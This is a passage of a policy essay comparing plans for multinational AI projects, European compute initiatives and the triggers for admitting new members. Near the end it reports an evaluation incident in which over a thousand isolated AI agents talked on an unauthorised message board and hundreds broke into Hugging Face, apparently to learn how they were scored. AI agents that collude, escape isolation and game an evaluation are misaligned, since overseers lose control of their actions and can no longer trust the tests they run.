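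The second scenario has a difficulty that he does not resolve. The belief that makes the allies desperate also makes control of AGI more valuable to the United States. A supply cut also has less time to work if AGI is close. If AGI is six months away, the chips that will train it are already in American data centres. The threat is strongest when governments expect an intelligence explosion but think it is several years away, because the leader then needs several more generations of chips. The allies would be unwise to count on such a period occurring, or on recognising it in time.

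MacAskill answers that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would not be asking for much. The United States would keep control of most decisions, and he notes that Intelsat's founders did not need credible threats either. This makes an agreement easier to imagine but less valuable to the allies. The United States would have most reason to refuse the clauses that would really constrain it, such as giving other founders a say over when to deploy a model.

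Countries that join also give up leverage. MacAskill and Hadshar observe that other countries could restrict essential chipmaking components to gain access to the model weights of a single government's AGI project. This would be less likely to work against a consortium that contained the whole supply chain. The United States therefore has a good reason to admit the Netherlands, which in turn has a reason to settle the terms before signing.

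### Aschenbrenner's two circles

Aschenbrenner reached a similar list of allies by different reasoning. In *The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, he expected the US government to act out of fear, after an alarming demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery that China had infiltrated American laboratories persuaded officials that the technology was decisive for war. Washington would recruit allies for what they could add, so they would not have to extract concessions. It would want Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for chips, and NATO members and other democracies for their industry.

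His model for this inner circle is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. This formally gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use, a stronger right than most AI plans offer. But Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. For an AI alliance, the precedent shows that a leading country may share work on a secret weapon in wartime and stop sharing once it has the weapon.

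The outer circle, which could include non-democracies, would be modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with members of this circle and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. He thinks China would then have no choice but to negotiate. He wants the alliance to be perhaps two years ahead at that point, because a lead of two months would leave no time to slow down for safety.

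MacAskill's founders would have shares and votes, but Aschenbrenner does not specify either for members of his alliance. He lists "helpful checks and balances" among its advantages but does not say what joining would let an ally prevent.

### The missing incentives

Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written in late 2024 after he had left OpenAI, describes a student asking him why a "CERN for AI" was controversial. He replied that it would go against some parties' interests, but later decided that this was the wrong answer. He came to think the biggest obstacle to support was that nobody had written a detailed plan that dealt with feasibility and fitted the incentives of companies and countries.

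He sketches his own version, in which a small coalition of companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree a plan for scaling up. They would pool their efforts to push AI well beyond human abilities only after these steps, and would then distribute the results. He wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with the rest of the Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea involved early, and some partnership with the EU. Unlike MacAskill, he does not set out voting shares.

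Brundage suggests beginning with small, reciprocal commitments. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%, so that neither takes a large risk in one step. The parties could also sign conditional commitments, which bind them only when enough others have signed. Conditional commitments would suit the allies' coalition in MacAskill's plan, since no small state wants to be the first to threaten Washington.

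Brundage also argues that companies might take part because they see a joint project as protection against nationalisation or crippling regulation, and that suppliers such as Nvidia could find new customers. But he acknowledges leaving open who would own and sell the resulting technology, which is the main question for companies whose value rests on selling frontier models. MacAskill goes somewhat further, proposing that the project hire one or more of the companies as contractors and let others buy shares. A developer that did not win a contract would still lose its right to train frontier models freely and get no vote in exchange. By Brundage's test, the plan lacks a convincing offer to those developers.

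### The American position in 2026

The United States had no national AGI project in 2026, and private companies built its frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June made it national policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI innovation and security (Federal Register, 2026).

The order set up a voluntary scheme and stated that it created no licensing requirement. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told the security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The government would then have up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and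 that some in the industry wanted 14.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more bluntly, ordering the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It thought the finding minor and said that other public models could do the same things.

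Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and access began to return the next day (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received permission for a general release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order says.

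These events support one assumption of the American-led plans, that Washington can make the companies obey. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day. But stopping a release is far easier than merging rival companies or paying for their training runs, and the legal basis for stopping one may be weak. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules fit the order poorly, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

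The plans' assumption that the United States would treat its close allies differently from everyone else holds up less well. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order made no exception for nationals of Britain or any other ally. It also covered the foreign researchers whose talent is supposed to be a reason for sharing. The government may have acted in haste, and it reversed the order within three weeks. Still, its first response when it saw a security risk in a frontier model was to treat all foreigners alike, whereas the founders of an allied consortium would need to distinguish allies from other foreigners.

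American policy in 2026 also looked closer to MacAskill's first scenario than to his second. The government worried about hacking and built its tests around it. A government can take that threat seriously without believing that AI will soon transform every kind of power, so the worry gives Washington little reason to make the concessions a treaty would require.

The US government completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Allies could not yet tell whether Washington would let them test the next American model, let alone own part of it.

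## Starting without the United States

Governments that do not want to wait for the United States could pool their chips, money and researchers, and bargain with it later, if at all. The two most developed plans for this are the Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI" and the bridge-power partnership that Abecassis, Bengio and their co-authors propose. On 2 December 2026, seven European states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is much smaller than either plan.

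The United States could begin alone and set the terms for later members. No other democracy could stay at the frontier by itself, so a consortium without the United States would be harder to start, because its founders would have to agree on funding and control before they had built anything. But no founder would start with a majority like the one the United States held in Intelsat, which its partners spent years negotiating away.

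### The European plan

*CERN for AI*, the Centre's first report, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, based its case on Europe's shortage of chips. It counted some 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers, most of them from an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024, or 56 times as many, and the report estimated the real gap at about a hundredfold because more of Microsoft's chips were new. The EU had also spread its investment so widely that a single machine could get at most about 5,000 of Nvidia's next superchips, while Google had ordered 400,000.

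The proposal was to spend €30 to €35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power. Researchers would work in a single hub, and the chips would be housed in one to five others. In the 2025 blueprint, the money comes mainly from the EU, member governments and companies, with some income from licences and renting out computing time. Part of the institution would resemble ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to pay outside teams for risky work. In-house teams would handle research that needs secrecy or a very fast exchange of ideas.

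The Centre for Future Generations also chose a legal form, the joint undertaking. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU set up these bodies, which have their own budgets and run research programmes together with states and companies. EuroHPC, which manages the EU's shared supercomputers, is one. A legal comparison that the Centre commissioned found the form a natural fit.

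EU governments could create such a body by qualified majority in the Council, so no single government could block it, and no parliament would have to ratify a new treaty. The Centre wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders because they are trusted partners in the EU's Horizon research programme. The arrangement is less attractive for them, since only the EU could change the institution's founding law.

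The blueprint appeared in January 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to put $100 billion into American data centres. The Centre replied that the richest developer would not necessarily win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just done well with far less money and progress was coming more from post-training and less from imitating human text. But frontier development remained expensive, as the cost of xAI's Grok 4 showed later that year.

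### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues think that states without frontier models have to choose between two kinds of vulnerability, which they call dependency and weakness. States that rely on American or Chinese systems become dependent, because the supplier's side could copy their data, hold back the best models, demand worse terms of trade or cut them off. States that avoid foreign systems could become weak by falling behind in productivity, science and military power.

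Seven months after the blueprint appeared, the US government's order against Anthropic made two frontier models unavailable abroad within a day. This was milder than the case feared in the blueprint, since Americans also lost access and the government relented in less than three weeks. Still, foreign users lost access because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

Governments can respond in several ways. They can import closed models, which are cheap at first, but the supplier can withdraw them. They can adopt open-weight models, which anyone can run because the developers publish the weights. They can each subsidise a national company, but each would then pay alone for what its neighbours are also building. The paper favours a multinational partnership, the only option it rates as good on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. That rating is a forecast, because nobody has tried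 such a partnership at the frontier.

The open-weight option is the hardest to dismiss, because it gives a government a model that nobody can switch off remotely, at little cost. The paper puts the lag behind closed models at three months for certain abilities, but at more than six months in its comparison of strategies. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the leaders. The paper accepts that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial uses.

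They give several reasons for not relying on open models. Licences can restrict use, as Meta's does for most military applications of its Llama models. States that trail the frontier also miss much of the income that pays for the next model. Their main worry is that security agencies will stop the release of weights once open models become dangerous enough, as governments once controlled nuclear technology and cryptography. The cryptography example partly weakens their case, since the United States relaxed most of those controls in the 1990s, when strong encryption was already spreading. If Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, a consortium would spend tens of billions to gain a few months and avoid relying on China.

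The paper cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Some supporters of such projects speak of an "Airbus for AI", and Airbus is the closer comparison. CERN produces discoveries for everyone, whereas European governments backed Airbus to sell a product in competition with American manufacturers. Airlines could then use competing offers to negotiate better terms.

### Chips, money and researchers

By the blueprint's count, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much computing power in October 2025 as the other six G7 countries together. The American total, about 1.08 million H100 equivalents, is probably too low. Microsoft's reported target for 2024 was larger, although it counted chips of all kinds, and many would have been weaker than an H100. The comparison also leaves out South Korea, India, the Netherlands and other countries that might join. But even if the ratio is well off,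 a consortium without the United States could not match American computing power.

The authors do not propose to match it. They think a partnership could get near the frontier by choosing its research bets well, and cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that came fairly close while spending less. The partnership would still need a large cluster of its own. Extending past trends, Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the leading developer:

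| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

At summer 2026 exchange rates, the Centre's €30 to €35 billion is worth $34 to $40 billion. That would pay for the leading cluster projected for 2028 and leave $14 to $19 billion for staff, electricity and research. On these projections, a group of rich countries could afford the plan.

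Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, well over twenty times the Centre's annual budget. Some of that infrastructure serves customers, which a consortium could leave to others. But developers also need a great deal of computing for the experiments that lead to the next model, and Abecassis and colleagues stress that staying at the frontier takes continuous research as well as one good training run. A consortium with one leading cluster might be able to build a frontier model once but not keep up afterwards.

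Researchers may be harder to get than chips. Meta had plenty of computing power and data, yet the authors think it struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They are optimistic about recruiting because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This figure overstates the talent the plan could draw on, because it counts people who may have left home decades ago, and not all of their home countries would be members. Juijn and colleagues found that only 71% of the AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe go on to work there, and that more than 13% leave for the United States.

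Data should be less of an obstacle, since most of what developers use is public. Expert labelling is the expensive part, and members could share its cost as they would the cost of a training run.

### Seven gigafactories

European governments have started paying for chips on a larger scale, but they are spreading them across many sites. In February 2025, the European Commission's release *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* announced plans for four "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven in July 2026. Most seem unlikely to be ready by 2027, since no contracts had been awarded when bidding opened.

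Reports differ on the funding for the EU's AI gigafactories. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, gives €10 billion of public money, which the Commission hopes will attract €20 billion from private investors. Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, puts the Commission's share at €5 billion and counts eighteen member states behind the project. Both can be right if those states supply the other €5 billion. That would require nearly €300 million from the average state, almost three times the €100 million France planned to contribute, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found only about €1 billion committed.

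Suppose all the money arrives. Each site would then get

€30 billion ÷ 7 ≈ €4.3 billion,

or $4.9 billion. That is somewhat less than the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2026 and under half of the figure for 2027. Spent on a single site, the same €30 billion would exceed the projection for 2028. The EU is therefore looking for enough money to build a frontier cluster, but it plans to divide it among sites that could not lead. The division has political advantages, since more countries get a data centre. The Centre had already criticised the EU's smaller "AI Factories" for lacking the scale and concentration that frontier work needs.

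One gigafactory would still be useful to a consortium. If each chip were as fast as two H100s, 100,000 of the gigafactory's chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. But companies would build and run the sites, and a consortium would have to compete with their other customers for months of uninterrupted time.

Nineteen EU countries back a scheme to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, which *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes as an attempt to build a European AI ecosystem. The European Commission (2025) also promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources. In November 2026 the Commission chose a network with centres in 17 countries to pilot a "virtual institute" for AI (Nauka w Polsce, *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie*, 2026). Because scientists can stay where they are,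 a virtual institute is easier to agree on than the single research hub in the Centre's plan, but it is also less like a frontier laboratory.

The sharing extended beyond Europe in the autumn of 2026, when Canada obtained access for its researchers and start-ups to Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and to the other machines that the EU helps to fund. Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, points out that Europe and Canada together still cannot match the huge American data centres. The deal is a small version of the pooling in the blueprint, in which the partners share machines but not a model.

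### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI comes closer to a consortium because its members intend to run a laboratory together. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiating states, with the European Commission alongside them. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment.

The laboratory will be a non-profit. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private pledges at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. At the launch, the governments had not yet settled what each would contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

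Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. Having advisers does not settle who allocates the computing time, which is the most important question in a project of this kind. The states are contributing machines that their own universities and companies also want to use.

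The only figure for that computing time comes from a weak source. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, gives 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use, and a year has 8,760 hours, so this would be the work of

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

chips running constantly. That is a little under half of Jupiter, or about a ninth of one gigafactory. If the chips are H100s working at 40% of their peak, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. This is seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take them seven years.

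The money is also modest. The private pledges come to €160 million a year, and 300 researchers costing €500,000 each would use up nearly all of it. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour, the computing time would be worth another €200 million a year. In that case the governments would be contributing more than the private partners, though in kind and not in cash. Compared with the Centre's plan and the gigafactories, EFAI is tiny:

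| Project | Money | Chips | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Enough to compete with the leaders | Proposal |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion sought | At least 700,000 at seven sites | Bidding opened in July |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion | About 11,400, if the reported hours are right | Launched, to start work in 2027 |

Reports disagree about what the laboratory is for. Telecompaper describes work on frontier AI models, while Le Fil IA describes research into untried architectures, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves. The budget fits the second description much better. The blueprint projects that the leading training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion, several times what EFAI can spend in a year. EFAI could test a new architecture on a small scale, but would need a gigafactory or a private partner to develop a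 successful one into a frontier model.

EFAI appears to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a public-private non-profit, the Frontier AI Initiative, in the first quarter of 2026. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, welcomed the plan's aim of developing models that "push the frontiers of AI" and its openness to partners outside Europe, and suggested including Canada, Switzerland and Britain. None of those three countries is among EFAI's initiators.

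The Centre's note also cited an estimate from Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. EFAI is due to open that year with little more than €1 billion in all, and its private pledges are spread over five years. If EFAI is the same project, its launch slipped by at least eight months. Delay is expensive because the cost of a leading model grows each year by a factor of 2.4 according to the blueprint, or 3.5 according to the Centre.

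European officials and scientists know that time is short. An EU envoy warned in late November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to stay in the AI race, according to Euronews' *Raport wysłannika UE* (2026). Four to seven of those months will pass before EFAI opens. Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026) reports that in the same month 54 entrepreneurs and scientists, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, called for a radical increase in AI investment in the next EU budget, which does not begin until 2028.

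### What a second-best model would be worth

Some experts would spend the money on specific applications of AI instead. When the German government announced a deal with Nvidia in October 2026, researchers told the Science Media Center in Cologne that Europe had the best chance of catching up in such applications (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*). On this view, a country with strong factories or hospitals should build on other people's general models and compete where it has expertise. Abecassis and colleagues also want to serve such industries, which need AI they can rely on. But they would spend first on the general model, because they think whoever controls it controls the applications built on it.

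Stan raises the separate problem that the gigafactories will still run on American chips. A consortium without the United States could still depend on it for supplies, and Washington could slow the project by refusing export licences. Abecassis and colleagues accept some of this dependence and would concentrate on models instead of trying to replace every foreign component at once. They hope that strong AI would later speed up work on the rest. A consortium that included the Netherlands and Germany, as EFAI does, could also retaliate because of those countries' place in the chip supply chain.

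Even if the partnership never caught up, its models would be "valuable cards" in later negotiations over AI, according to the proposal. This is reasonable, because a government with a fairly good model of its own can refuse bad terms. If an American supplier cut it off, it would fall back by some months instead of losing advanced AI. The supplier would know this, so threatening to cut off access would be much less effective.

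Open-weight models already provide some of this protection for free. A partnership's model adds bargaining power mainly where governments would not trust Chinese weights, as in defence and critical infrastructure, or if China stops allowing their release. Those cases are important, and a government would need to start building a laboratory before the releases stopped. But they justify a smaller and more specialised effort than competing across the whole frontier.

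The value of second place also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI matters about as much as electricity, a model six months behind the best is nearly as useful, and partial success is well worth having. But if AI sharply accelerates its own development, a six-month lag could become an enormous gap, and the partnership's leverage would lose its value when its members most wanted to use it.

A consortium of this kind could also become the allied coalition that MacAskill wants formed before anyone negotiates with Washington. The Centre's founding members would include four of his eight allies: Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. EFAI includes only two of the eight, Germany and the Netherlands. Neither consortium includes Japan or South Korea, whose chip materials and memory give the allies much of their leverage over the United States.

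## What sets off the next widening of membership

A consortium that starts without Japan or South Korea can admit them later, and an American-led project can promise its allies a bigger say later. Either change depends on a trigger, which is an event, date or test that sets off the next step. The plans rely on five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Who decides that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
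| Calendar date | A permanent treaty by 2045 at the latest (MacAskill) | Nobody has to |
| Capability threshold | A permanent treaty within five years of AGI (MacAskill) | An expert committee |
| Financing round | 23% of the equity, on sale in stages (MacAskill) | Whoever controls the sale |
| Admission test and vote | Full and partial membership (Centre for Future Generations) | The existing members |
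| Political shock | A serious AI incident | Each government for itself |

A trigger for widening membership protects the weaker members only if the leader cannot delay it and it occurs while those members still have bargaining power.

### Calendar dates

The leading country can delay the changes due on a fixed date, even though nobody can dispute that the date has arrived. The Intelsat conference of 1969 opened on time, but the permanent treaty came three years late, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. MacAskill's draft treaty also sets a deadline for the permanent arrangements without a rule for what happens if members miss it. If the leading country's extra votes lapsed on the deadline unless all members agreed otherwise, delay would hurt that country instead of its allies.

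A deadline set outside any treaty is an even weaker trigger. In September 2025, more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and industry experts called for international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Governments had not reached one by early December 2026, and the deadline did not oblige any of them to hold a conference.

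Fixed dates also don't adjust to the pace of the technology. A renegotiation in 2032 might come before AI has changed much, when the leader sees no reason to make concessions, or well after the leader has stopped needing anyone else.

### The declaration of AGI

MacAskill ties the deadline to the development of AGI. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's note, the members must make definitive arrangements within five years of that development or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The 2045 date matters only if AGI arrives after 2040, or if the members never agree that it has arrived.

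The parties could easily disagree about whether AGI has been reached. The draft's strict definition covers economically useful tasks in general, not only mental work, so on a literal reading the countdown to the next widening would not start until robots could do plumbing and nursing. The condition that AI must be cheaper than human experts could delay it further. While chips were scarce, an AI system that could do everything an expert can might still cost more, and so would not yet count.

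The draft leaves the decision to an expert committee "if necessary", but does not describe how the project would choose the experts. Their appointment is not on the draft's list of major decisions, which need a two-thirds majority, so a simple majority would be enough. With 52% of the votes, the United States could appoint the people who decide when its own privileges come up for renegotiation. Any delay would prolong the interim terms, up to the limit in 2045.

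Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem. Their contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would change once OpenAI's board declared AGI, so the two companies had opposite interests in the declaration. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify it. An AI treaty could also require independent verification, for instance by a committee with half its members chosen by the United States and half by the other founders.

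The United States could not easily hide AGI from the other founders. Half of the project's computing power would be in their countries, so they would know roughly what the models could do. But knowing this would not help them much if the committee read the definition of AGI strictly.

### A timeline from 2029 to 2034

If the committee declares AGI in July 2029, the permanent treaty is due by July 2034. What the allies can get before then depends on how fast the economy changes and how long the United States needs their chips. The table combines the treaty's deadline with some historical rates. The new Intelsat treaty entered into force four years after the conference to negotiate it opened. AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations. TSMC reached volume production at its first Arizona factory about four and a half years after announcing it. The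 last two columns show the size of the leader's economy if it grows at an ordinary 3% a year and if it doubles every year, which MacAskill considers possible after an intelligence explosion.

| Date | Event | Economy at 3% growth | Economy doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2029 | The committee declares AGI | 1.00 | 1 |
| July 2030 | Latest start for talks at Intelsat's pace | 1.03 | 2 |
| July 2033 | Chips bought in 2029 reach their average lifespan | 1.13 | 16 |
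| January 2034 | A chip factory announced in July 2029 starts volume production | 1.14 | 23 |
| July 2034 | The permanent treaty is due | 1.16 | 32 |
| July 2037 | The treaty takes effect if it is as late as Intelsat's | 1.27 | 256 |

With ordinary growth, the allies would be in a fairly good bargaining position in 2030, because the United States would have to replace most of its chips within three years and a new American factory would not be ready in time. By early 2034 the factory would be open, though it would still need Dutch machines. A leader that wanted better terms could therefore prolong the talks until just before the deadline.

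If the leader's economy doubled every year, it would be 32 times its original size by the deadline, and the allies' money would hardly matter unless their economies had grown as well. By then, AI might also have shortened the four and a half years it takes to build a factory.

The real shift in power could come before 2029. Doing AI research is a narrower task than doing every job more cheaply than people, so AI would probably manage it first. If that happened in 2028, the permanent treaty might not follow for up to six years. The allies would do better to ask for a conference within a few months of the declaration, much as the Europeans did in 1964, or for a trigger tied to the automation of AI research. They would also need a right to inspect the project's research, because the public might not notice for some time that AI research had been automated.

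### Smaller thresholds

The Centre for Future Generations would use several smaller thresholds instead of a single declaration. Its "Responsible Governance Plan" would list which changes to the institution's rules should follow when AI reaches certain abilities. For instance, if releasing a model became risky enough, a new layer of oversight would take effect. If models became extremely useful militarily, staff might need security clearances, or the institution might centralise its work. The Centre expects such changes to come under tremendous pressure and wants the members to agree on them beforehand.

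An independent Mission Alignment Board would write the plan, and a board of government representatives would approve it. The governments would choose the Mission Alignment Board's first members, who would then propose their own successors for the governments to approve. This protects against a dominant member better than MacAskill's committee does, although governments could still refuse a plan they disliked. One passage in the blueprint also requires the executive director's approval, which would let the director veto new limits on the director's own power.

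None of the Centre's examples would admit new members. Stricter vetting and centralisation would make it harder for new states to join, and existing members might lose some access to the most sensitive research. A capability threshold can therefore restrict participation as easily as expand it. Founders who want control to be shared more widely as AI becomes more capable would have to write that into the plan, perhaps by giving partial members a vote on releases above a certain level of risk.

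Several governments have endorsed a milder version of the idea. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds or who would measure them. Crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting, so a state leading in AI would risk little by agreeing to this.

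### Financing rounds

MacAskill reserves 23% of the equity for later members and would sell it in stages to pay for successive training runs. These sales would be better timed than the AGI clause because the project needs the money before it trains the next model. New investors could join and bargain over the terms while the outcome was still uncertain.

This works only if the project really needs their money, and the cost estimates differ enormously. Against the $1 trillion that Forethought's note expects for the largest training run by the end of the decade, the trend in the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues gives, for 2030,

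$6.6 billion × 2.4² ≈ $38 billion.

At the higher price, 23% comes to $230 billion, which would be hard to raise without new partners. At the lower price, it comes to less than $9 billion, a small fraction of what American companies spend on AI infrastructure each year, so the United States could put off a sale for years without slowing the project.

The draft does not list the sale of shares among the major decisions, so the United States could open or postpone a round with its own votes. It could also fill a round without admitting any country, because companies worth more than $1 trillion may buy shares. Most of those companies are American, and they would have no votes. If the project became very profitable, it could pay for later runs from its income and never offer the remaining shares.

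A country that wanted to join would thus depend on a seller with little reason to hurry. A fixed schedule that set aside a certain share of each round for governments would help. The price would matter too, since a country that bought in after AGI might pay many times what the founders paid.

Belfield's plan has a similar trigger but no shares. Each new generation of chips would cost more, which would be a natural occasion to bring in more allies. But the United States could largely determine whether the previous stage counted as a success.

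### Admission by vote

Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, a country that wants to join would start the process by finding a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact and guides it through the negotiations. The applicant would have to meet criteria fixed in advance, possibly including democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and pay a contribution. The members would then vote.

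Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and get votes and access to the more secure research. Partial members could work on cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. This would let a cautious consortium bring in a country early and find out whether that country could keep secrets. But the Centre sets no date or test for moving up, so a country could remain a partial member indefinitely.

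The Centre would protect the founders permanently. Strategic decisions, including changes to the policy on expansion, could need a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders. It leaves the exact threshold to negotiation. If all 30 EU and EEA states joined Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders, and the threshold were two thirds with equal votes, then

33 × ⅔ = 22

founders would have to agree, and 12 could block a change however many members joined later. No single state would have a veto under this rule. The danger is a coalition of founders that want to keep their own shares of the contracts, computing time and influence.

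The Centre also proposes suspending a member's voting rights, restricting its access to sensitive technology and, for serious breaches such as passing technology on without permission, expelling it. It thinks too few international organisations have such rules. They could make admission easier, since admitting the wrong member would be a less permanent mistake, although an expelled member would keep what it had learned.

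MacAskill puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep a state out. Under the draft treaty, refusing a state that is willing to invest and obey the rules is a major decision, which takes two thirds of the votes. The main text of the note also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, for a refusal. These rules favor applicants and would help China in particular, because one hostile founder could not keep it out. But countries join by buying equity, and the United States could decide that none was for sale.

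The champion system comes from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact founded by Singapore, New Zealand and Chile. South Korea asked to join in September 2021 and became a member in May 2024. If costs follow the trend in the blueprint, a leading training run becomes about ten times more expensive over a period that long. An AI consortium would have to admit members much faster, or its terms would be out of date before new members signed them.

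### The shocks of 2026

A political shock is the least formal trigger and may be the most likely one to start a large project. In Forethought's note, MacAskill gives this as a main reason to work out the details now, "in case some event triggers a sudden and large change in political sentiment". Aschenbrenner also expected fear to push the US government to act. The leader cannot control when a shock comes, but it can choose how to respond, and may become more protective. In June 2026, when American officials learned of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, they cut off foreigners' access to them.

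In a more dramatic incident in July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

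On 21 September, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched their call for control of frontier AI. The launch included 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, the total was 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories mentioned AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which fits the July break-in, although they named no company. They wanted mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents and the possible UN-linked institution. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

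Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies that day and invited others to sign. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed.

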